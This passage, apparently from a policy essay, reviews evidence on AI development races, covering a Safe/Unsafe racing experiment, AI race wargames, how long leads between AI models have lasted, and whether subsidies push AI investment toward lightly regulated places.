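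Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

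The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to match the rival's choice, so this is a coordination game like the one in RAND's model.

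Players could also change their choice from round to round, which makes a little unsafe development very attractive. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even in the riskiest version, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. With a maximum risk of 60%, the player can expect about 103.

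### What the players did

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gamble in a separate task, to influence how often players chose Unsafe, but found no relationship. The first result is less surprising given how little one Unsafe choice harms the player in either version.

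After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two versions is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in the main regressions, which control for players' backgrounds. Those backgrounds differed greatly between versions because the researchers ran the versions one after another. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

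The findings that gave the paper its title come from an exploratory analysis of patterns the researchers had not committed to testing. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the full regression, the coefficient is 0.640 for a player whose own last choice was Safe (p = 0.001). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe.

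The coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had planned, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout. This suggests that part of the apparent reaction to a rival reflects lasting differences between pairs. Both players' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier in the race, and the researchers warn against interpreting any of these coefficients as causal.

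The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In a regression with one coefficient for race position, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe (0.106, p < 0.1), the opposite of what the title suggests. The full regression lets the effect of position vary with both players' last moves. Adding up its coefficients gives these effects of being one step further ahead, where a negative number means fewer Unsafe choices.

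| Last round | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The columns differ in whether the regression controls for the player's first-round choice. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this is statistically significant only in the second column (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 in the first). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead seem to have been more likely to continue. The effect of position differs significantly with the player's own last move. One possible explanation is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who would choose it in any position.

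Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which simulated players copy successful strategies, and it reproduces the broad differences between the versions. But they chose the model's strategies after seeing the data, and the model fits best when payoffs have only a weak influence on which strategies spread. The fit therefore adds little evidence that competitive pressure caused the human players' choices.

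### What this leaves open about AI

In every version of the experiment, the winner got 100 points and the loser got none, so the results can't show whether a bigger prize leads to more corner-cutting. Theory gives a reason to expect it would. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied a similar race among simulated players. At a risk of 60%, unsafe players took over when the prize per round was much larger than the earnings per round. In very long races, where the prize mattered less than those earnings, safe players did better.

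Players who chose Unsafe in the experiment also risked only their own earnings, while an AI disaster could harm rivals and people who took no part in the race. Han and his co-authors report that their theoretical results hold when racers share the setback, but real people might be more careful when their choices could hurt someone else, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

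In the riskiest version of the game, losing was sometimes better than winning. This makes it a poor model of a race to dangerous AI, where the country that came second would not be protected from the winner's risk. If one player chooses Unsafe for nine rounds, while the other starts with Safe and then copies, the first player wins by half a step but faces a 90% chance of losing everything, and can expect 11.8 points. The loser keeps 16.6 points for certain.

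The players in the experiment were individuals competing for a few pounds, and none of them received a subsidy. They decided within two minutes, while a government takes months to make such a decision because its ministries disagree and it has to answer to voters.

### Patent races and other contests

Economists have run experiments on racing for decades, but few of these experiments involve danger. Fernández Domingos and Han describe a patent-race experiment by Daniel Zizzo (2002) as one of the few earlier studies of a repeated technology race. Its players were uncertain about the technology and the course of the race. Patent races are useful for studying how hard people compete when they are ahead or behind, but we can learn little from them about safety, because a player who spends more on research wastes money at worst.

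Other contest experiments study risk-taking directly. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take more risks when this improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, and when more of the reward goes to the winner. The last finding comes closest to being experimental evidence on the prize gap. Results also vary with the rules, the players' gender and whether they won or lost earlier contests.

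Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, and found that those just behind the leaders took greater risks than either the leaders or those far behind. This resembles the prediction in some racing models that a close laggard is more dangerous than a distant one. But a weightlifter who attempts too much only fails the lift, so these studies show how competition affects boldness, not whether it makes people more willing to endanger others.

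### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games come closer to the politics of AI because teams can negotiate, spy and form alliances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game is "radically transformative", meaning it would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

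Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, although some at conferences had up to 60. The types of group listed include AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but not government. At least 39 of the 43 sessions had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Several patterns recurred:

- Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until late in the game.
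- In most sessions, states raced through companies, which they supported with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, states competed directly.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner.
- In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- A few sessions produced agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and at least one party usually cheated.

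No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Many of these players knew a good deal about AI risk, so ignorance probably doesn't explain this. The games usually went better when players paused before developing AI that advanced, or when states coordinated.

The end of a game is a poor guide to the end of a real race, so the players' refusal to delay may be less alarming than it sounds. Players nearing the last turn have little reason to protect a reputation or keep a promise, and they don't have to live in the world they create. Repeated-game theory also predicts that cooperation will break down when everyone knows which round is the last.

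Both the rules and the facilitators tilted the game towards a race. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and they set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The design therefore partly explains why governments fell behind. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and later wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions and otherwise relied on memory and some reports to clients. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

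The game also had a teaching purpose from the start. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which drew on 30 earlier sessions, lists education and raising awareness among the game's aims. A game meant to teach the dangers of racing needs a race to happen. To find out whether competition causes teams to neglect safety, the organisers would have to run otherwise identical sessions with a weaker incentive to win, which they have not done. The sessions are better evidence that events such as a laggard attacking the leader are possible than of how likely they are.

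### Games with government officials

RAND has run games with policymakers and asked them directly about a race. Girven, who works on the programme, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders among the players. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already built it and asks the government for help. The players advise the US president.

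Across six runs, players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules. Players who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people who believe in a prize for being first also tend to support racing. It does not show that the belief causes the support, because a player who already distrusted China might both expect a first-mover advantage and want a tough response. Every run also began with a huge Chinese programme, so the results don't show what the same people would have recommended without one.

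More recent exercises have involved senior officials but have not simulated a race. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 officials per country played cabinet members facing an AI-related crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same RAND series, describes ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. These exercises show that governments will take part in such games, but not how officials would respond to a rival's subsidies.

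### The missing experiment

No study described here varies both the prize gap and a subsidy in a race where everyone shares the risk. Researchers could do this by changing the 2026 experiment. Some pairs would compete for prizes of 100 and 0, and others for 60 and 40. The total would stay the same, so any difference in behaviour would come from the gap. In a disaster, both players would lose their earnings, as would a third person with no say in the race.

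Players would receive a budget in each round and divide it between speed and safety. The researchers would give a larger budget to neither player, one player or both, because in models, subsidizing one developer can have a different effect from subsidizing two. In another version, players could spend the extra money only on safety. Some people could race against a computer that chose its moves at random, which would show whether a rival's unsafe move causes an unsafe reply.

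The study would need more people than the 2026 experiment. Based on how much individual players differed in that experiment, detecting a five-percentage-point change in the share of Unsafe choices would take roughly 360 people per group, or about 1,450 across four groups. Paying each of them the earlier maximum of £7 would cost a little over £10,000. The study would need still more people once the researchers allowed for players in a pair influencing each other.

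Researchers could test officials with a small change to existing games, though the players would still be individuals. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of simulations. In future runs, organisers could tell randomly chosen groups that a lead in AGI would last for decades and tell the others that rivals would catch up within six months. If the first groups recommended larger subsidies or fewer safety checks, that would be much better evidence that believing a lead will last changes what officials advise.

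## Whether being first in AI has paid so far

Racing models and experiments fix the prize in advance, giving the winner 100 and the loser 40 or nothing. In AI, the size of the prize depends on how much the leaders have gained and how long they have kept it. Business researchers have studied for decades whether being first pays in other industries, and their answers are more cautious than those of most politicians.

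### How being first can pay, and what it costs

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, described three ways a company can gain by entering a market first. It can build a lead in technology by learning from experience or winning a patent race. It can buy scarce inputs before its rivals do. Its customers may also find it costly to switch to a later product. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each customer as more people use it. But followers can copy the pioneer's research without paying for it, wait to see what customers want, or enter with newer technology while the pioneer still depends on its old plant.

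*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) reviews later evidence and finds that pioneers often win a larger share of the market. Among money-market funds, for example, the first entrant had an average share of 29%, the second 19% and the third 6%. Gains in profit are less certain. In one large set of business data, pioneers were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Followers have also become quicker. Around 1900, nearly 33 years passed on average before the maker of a major new product faced a competitor. For products launched between 1967 and 1986, that gap was 3.4 years.

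Lieberman and Montgomery also ask what a company was first to do. Google was first with the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, which its researchers published in 2017. OpenAI was first to turn it into a mass-market product, with ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of Google's early research therefore ended up helping a competitor.

The mechanisms differ in strength across the AI industry.

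| Mechanism | Models | Chips and data centres | Use across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Useful, but much of it leaks | Strong, because factory know-how spreads slowly | Early users gain experience; later users get better tools |
| Scarce inputs | Researchers and data, for which rivals can bid | Strong: advanced packaging, fast memory, power | Weak |
| Switching costs | Low for many business customers, higher for habitual chatbot users | High where software suits one maker's chips | Rise as firms build procedures around one supplier |
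| Network effects | Weak so far | Moderate, since programmers write for common chips | Mostly weak |
| Free-riding by followers | Strong | Limited | Strong |

### How long leads in AI models last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. After GPT-4 lost the lead, 17 other models led in turn until June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of those leads, at 98 days. By September 2026, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score.

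These figures understate how long companies stay ahead, because a new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days from September 2024. By Epoch AI's dates and scores, four more OpenAI models led for about seven months in 2025, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them in November. Some new leaders also outscored the previous one by less than the margin of error, so several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

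Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Individual models have typically led for weeks and companies sometimes for months, but the United States has led for the whole period.

How far followers trail depends on what researchers measure.

| Comparison | Lag | Period |
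|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, Epoch index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, furniture assembly questions | About 7 months | 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Chinese behind American models, Epoch index | 7 months on average | 2023 to December 2025 |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by treating an open-weight model as caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months, so the gap has not been closing on this measure. The furniture result, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, comes from a test of visual reasoning.

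The true gap may be larger than four months. Developers can tune models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* compares these with private tests and suggests that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap would then be nearly eight months. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch cannot score them.

The hacking result comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), in which the British government's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like the best closed models of four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through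 most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat them. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. One good release can apparently widen a gap that had been narrowing for a year.

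Gaps between AI models are easier to interpret in months than in percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports Stanford University's estimate that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong uses Epoch's index to argue that if the top model's edge has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the industry is no longer winner-take-all. But a percentage on this index depends on where the scale starts. In June 2026 the best American model scored 161 and the best Chinese one 153, a gap of 5%. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 13%. On either scale, the Chinese model had roughly reached the level of an American model from six months earlier.

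### Who earns the money

A company can keep its customers after losing the top score on the index. In April 2026, use of Anthropic's Claude had risen by more than 40% but was still far behind ChatGPT's, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. ChatGPT had kept its users even though the top-scoring model had changed many times. This is some of the best evidence for a first-mover advantage in AI, although users also stayed partly because OpenAI's later models were good.

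Revenue is more evenly divided. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion that month, and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September, citing unnamed sources. The companies may count revenue differently, and revenue is not profit. Still, Anthropic released its first chatbot months after ChatGPT and reached similar revenue within about three and a half years. Being first may have won OpenAI many habitual users but not the business market.

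Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described the market as fiercely competitive in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), but warned that it could still become concentrated. A frontier model is expensive to train, but once trained it can serve many customers and products, so large developers have lower costs per customer. A successful developer can spend its revenue on the next training run, and a cloud company that owns the chips might favour its own models.

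The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) are more sceptical. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they point out that AI products have few of the network effects that kept earlier technology companies dominant. Someone who joins a social network needs their friends to be there, but a programmer can use Claude even if every colleague uses ChatGPT. They cite claims that users increasingly switch between models according to cost and convenience. They also accept that developers might keep customers by offering models that are faster, more reliable or need less human supervision.

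These two positions are compatible, because high training costs can concentrate an industry in a few companies without giving the first one a lasting lead. Since early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held the top position on Epoch's index, which suggests that the industry has room for only a few leaders and that none of them can stay ahead for long.

A company's gain can also be much larger than its country's. Suppose 70% of the leading American developer's extra revenue comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from another American developer. The United States gains only the other 30%, and some of that may go to foreign shareholders, such as the Gulf funds that invest in American AI. A country can also gain in ways that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as through military use or the power to cut off a rival. OpenAI's revenue is therefore a poor measure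 of what a government might be competing for.

### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that the comparison with a race is misleading. The space race ended when someone landed on the Moon, but AI has no such end point, because the loser can keep developing its systems and catch up. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They think a government that wants a permanent lead should tell the public it is planning for domination and stop calling it a race.

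Their other main argument is that a leader's work often helps its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that it was worth training models to work through a problem before answering, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If ideas spread this way, a leader that speeds up will also speed up its rivals.

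Chipmaking has no finish line either, so it is a good test of this argument. Manufacturers introduce new generations of chips every few years, yet some leads have lasted for decades. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet produced working chips with it.

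Endless competition is therefore not enough to make leads short. Arbel and Tokson recognise this problem and respond that ASML's position rests on huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, while AI research spreads through papers, online access to models and engineers who change jobs. This is convincing, but it changes their argument, because the length of a lead then depends on how quickly knowledge spreads, whether or not there is a finish line.

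The history of memory chips shows how a lead can sustain itself. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung earned high profits at the start of each new generation, when it had few competitors, and used them to be first with the next one. But it needed a great deal of outside money to get there. In lithography, some companies that were first with a new generation of machines failed because suppliers of masks and light-sensitive chemicals weren't ready. ASML was founded in 1984, when its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon were already making similar equipment, and later became first with one very difficult technology.

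AI models depend on chips, so a durable lead in hardware can support a fragile lead in software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. A company that reserved both early could build data centres that its rivals could not. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that five large cloud companies owned over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Most of them did not pioneer language models but already had enough money to buy scarce hardware, so their advantage came more from wealth than from timing.

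This may also explain why the United States has stayed ahead while its companies keep overtaking each other. American developers can copy each other's ideas and buy the same chips, while Chinese developers can copy many of those ideas but face export controls on chips. Arbel and Tokson think o1 weakened the effect of these controls by making better algorithms more important. Chinese models have remained months behind since then, so the controls still have some effect, but nobody has measured how much of the lag they cause.

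### Countries that used a technology best

A country may gain less from inventing a technology first than from using it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which studies technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers. Such technologies take decades to raise productivity. Ding argues that the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to apply them gains the most.

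He compares three periods:

- In Britain's Industrial Revolution, he gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many industries than to the rapid growth of cotton textiles.
- Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American manufacturing, with mechanical engineers to support it.
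- In the late twentieth century, Japanese companies took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American firms adopted computers more widely and Japan fell behind.

Ding argues against an older view, from George Modelski and William Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), that a country becomes dominant by innovating first in the fastest-growing industries and earning high profits there before others catch up. Britain fits both accounts because it was early to invent machines and to use them. The American and Japanese cases distinguish between the accounts better, but they are only two cases, and the countries differed in many other ways. America's large domestic market, for example, would have helped it in the late nineteenth century under either theory.

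Invention could also be more valuable in AI than in machine tools, because a developer can cut off access to a closed AI model in seconds. A foreign factory that bought an American machine tool in 1900 could keep using it after relations soured. Open-weight models reduce this danger, since users keep their copies, but Späth thinks their ability to keep pace depends on a growing struggle between companies that protect their best models and others that try to copy them.

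So far, falling prices have favoured countries and firms that adopt later. AISI compared what two models cost on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. But early users had those five months to learn what the tools are good for, and going by Ding's argument, such skills probably last longer than any particular model.

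### Leads in military technology

Some military leads have been very short and others very long. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of them in the Second. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected military systems based on commercial AI to spread quickly and give the first country little lasting advantage. He expected systems with no civilian use to spread more slowly.

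Stealth aircraft are closer to the second kind. The American F-117 entered service in 1983 and China's J-20 in 2017. At the other extreme, Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906. Britain had a much larger fleet of those older ships, so being first reduced the value of its existing lead, and Germany had ships comparable to *Dreadnought* within about three years.

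The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which gave it an enormous military advantage, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. This fits Arbel and Tokson's claim that a temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader is willing to attack or credibly threaten its rival. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, since many of the systems involved are not connected to networks.

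A short lead can still produce lasting gains in security, depending partly on how a country uses it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A government with early access to the best hacking model could find and repair weaknesses in its power grid before attackers had a similar model, and the repairs would remain after the lead ended. The same government might use its lead to break into a rival's systems and keep that access.

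### AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI. A leader would then improve faster because it was ahead, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

A follower can fall further behind in progress while staying the same amount of time behind. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the leader reaches a point where its AI doubles the speed of research. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old speed, while the follower only reaches the point where the speed-up begins. The gap in progress has doubled. But the follower's research then speeds up too, so it takes six months to get to where the leader is now and remains six months behind. The delay also stays the same with a larger speed-up, as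 long as both developers follow the same path.

Self-improvement would therefore make each month of a lead more valuable without making the lead last longer. To extend the lead, the leader would have to use its greater capability to slow the follower. For example, the leader might earn enough to buy most of the available chips, or a government might use the leader's AI to sabotage the rival's research. Copying would shorten the lead by letting the follower reach the same capability faster than the leader did.

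Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is beginning to speed up research. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An April report listed by Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are a single improvement in method and need not mean that AI is improving itself.

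Other evidence points to steady progress. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If each advance were making the next one come faster, the line should eventually bend upwards. It could still be too early to see this, and equal steps on the index might represent ever larger gains in ability. Leads were also short up to June 2026, with no sign that the front-runner was pulling away.

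Arbel and Tokson expect the process to run into limits. Larger training runs bring diminishing returns, and better software doesn't remove the need for factories, chips and electricity. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, many times what the United States added that year and roughly a third of total American capacity. Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that it added more than the whole American grid. If electricity became the main constraint, a developer with slightly worse software and much more power might overtake the leader.

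### What a longer lead is worth

Much of the disagreement about the value of being first is about how long a lead would last. Suppose a lead is worth 10 units a month, and future gains lose 1% of their value for each month of waiting. The next table shows the value of leads of different lengths under these assumptions.

| Length of lead | Comparable case | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median leading model since GPT-4 | 16 |
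| 4 months | Closed models over open-weight models, early 2026 | About 40 |
| 7 months | United States over China, average to December 2025 | 67 |
| 10 years | Somewhat less than the pioneers' 12 to 14 years of higher profits | 697 |
| Permanent | None so far in AI | 1,000 |

A ten-year lead is worth about 70% as much as a permanent one, so a country doesn't need to stay ahead forever to gain a very large benefit. But the same benefit of 10 a month cannot be right for every lead in the table, because an American lead over China includes military benefits that one American company's lead over another does not.

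Even a small chance that a lead will be permanent greatly raises its expected value. If a lead will probably last four months but has a 4% chance of lasting forever, its expected value is about 80, twice that of a lead certain to last four months. People who agree about what has happened in AI so far can therefore disagree sharply about how much to spend on getting ahead if they assign different odds to a permanent lead.

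The market record cannot settle a question about a chance that small. By September 2026, GPT-4 and the 17 later leaders counted up to June had all lost the top place on Epoch's index. If each of those 18 leads had independently had a 4% chance of being permanent, there would still have been about a 50% chance that all of them would end.

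## Whether subsidised investment moves to less cautious places

A government can want AI investment without expecting any lasting benefit from being first. Data centres bring construction work and tax revenue, and a developer's headquarters brings well-paid staff. Governments that compete for these with subsidies may also compete with lighter rules, and AI work could end up wherever officials require the least caution. Placing an activity where the rules on it are lighter is called regulatory arbitrage.

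### How rules enter the choice of a location

A company choosing a location adds up the value of the subsidy, power, land and talent that each place offers, then subtracts the cost of following its rules. Suppose two places differ only in their rules, which cost a project 6 more in the more cautious place. That place has to offer 6 more in subsidy to tie. If its electricity or engineers were worth 6 more to the company, it would tie with an equal subsidy. If they were worth 10 more, it could offer 3 less than its rival and still win.

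A strict rule therefore drives away only the projects that were already close to going elsewhere. If the cautious place's other advantages ranged evenly from 0 to 30 across 100 projects, a rule costing each project 6 would send about 20 of them away, and a subsidy of 3 from the rival place would draw away about 10 more.

A government that fears losing a project can also drop the rule. *Subsidy Competition as an Auction* (Slattery, 2021) lists "relaxed regulations" beside grants, cheap loans and land among the things an American state can offer a firm. Suppose the rule prevents harm worth 20, of which only 2 would fall on local people. If the government drops the rule, it saves a subsidy of 6, while local people lose 2 and people elsewhere lose 18. AI safety rules are more exposed to this than noise limits, because neighbours suffer most of the noise from a data centre, while a dangerous model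 could do damage anywhere.

### Which rules a company can escape by moving

Whether moving helps a company avoid a rule depends on what the rule covers. A site rule covers a building and what happens in it. A developer rule covers a company because of where it is based or where it works. A market rule covers anyone who offers a model to people in a territory.

| Rule | Example | Effect of moving the data centre | Effect of moving the headquarters |
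|---|---|---|---|
| Site rule | Air permit for a data centre's gas turbines | Escapes the rule | None |
| Developer rule | Orders to a company under its home country's law | Usually none | May escape, if the home government allows the transfer |
| Market rule | EU AI Act duties on general-purpose models | None | None |

A developer can escape the rules for selling in a market only by giving up that market. Meta did so in part in 2024, when it said it would withhold from the EU a new model that could handle images, citing unpredictable regulation. A developer that earns 30 from European customers and pays 6 to follow European rules, for example, would lose 24 by leaving.

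Real laws often combine these types. New York's frontier-model law, as legislators passed it in 2025, covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a developer with New York customers gains little by training its models in Texas. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Because the controls applied to the developer, Anthropic could not have avoided them by renting servers in another state. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month.

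A subsidy can therefore draw a data centre to a lightly regulated place without changing the safety rules on the models it runs. It would be more dangerous if subsidies moved developers beyond the reach of those rules, or if governments weakened developer and market rules because they feared such a move.

### What American states pay to win a firm

Economists have studied competition for firms mostly among American states, which share a currency and a national market. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, treats each subsidy deal as an auction in which states raise their offers until only one is left. She collected data on deals and state spending from 2002 to 2017 by hand. Nobody can observe where a firm would have gone without a subsidy, which Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms* gives as one reason economists had neglected the question. The campaign group Good Jobs First explains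 that Slattery relied on deals with a known runner-up because the runner-up shows what the winner had to beat.

An auction can do some good by sending a factory to the state that values it most. If one state values it at 120 and another at 100, and the firm likes both equally, the first state wins by paying about 100 and keeps a gain of 20. If both value it at 100, the firm receives the full 100. In Slattery's estimates, competition raises total welfare by less than 5% compared with a ban on subsidies, and the firms take all of the surplus. Good Jobs First also reports her warning that even small errors in what states expect from a deal could wipe out the gain.

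Ossa's *A Quantitative Analysis of Subsidy Competition in the U.S.* (2019) reports that state and local subsidies to attract firms cost $45 billion in 2015, about 30% of average state and local business taxes. In his model of trade and migration between states, each state has a strong incentive to gain at the others' expense. A 2015 version of the paper estimated the benefit of ending the competition at up to 3.9% of real income in manufacturing. A later version concludes that actual subsidies are closer to what states would choose if they cooperated than to what they would choose in an all-out contest, though escalation could be very costly.

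Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, put the average subsidy negotiated with a single firm at $178 million. The firm typically promised 1,500 jobs, or nearly $120,000 per job. Poorer places paid more per job, yet firms tended to choose places that were richer and more urban than average, which suggests that other advantages often outweighed the money.

Most subsidised firms would probably have made the same choice without the subsidy. The Cato Institute, which opposes such subsidies, claims that they changed only a small fraction of investment decisions. Timothy Bartik, an economist who reviewed 30 studies in 2018, estimated that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it. Officials pay anyway because they can't tell which firms an incentive will sway and because their rivals pay. A city official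 in Columbus, Ohio, quoted by the Mercatus Center, said that the city didn't love incentives but "will not disarm".

### What happened when pollution rules differed

These studies concern money rather than rules, which are the source of the fear about AI. The closest evidence on rules comes from tests of the "pollution haven" hypothesis, which holds that dirty industries move to places with weak environmental laws. American air-quality law offers a good test because federal regulators demand more of factories in counties that miss the national standards than of factories in neighbouring counties that meet them, where wages and taxes are similar.

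Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson (2000) used factory records from 1963 to 1992 and found that stricter status cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Michael Greenstone (2002) estimated that, over 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. That figure overstates the national loss because each job that moves from a strict county to a lenient one widens the gap between them by two.

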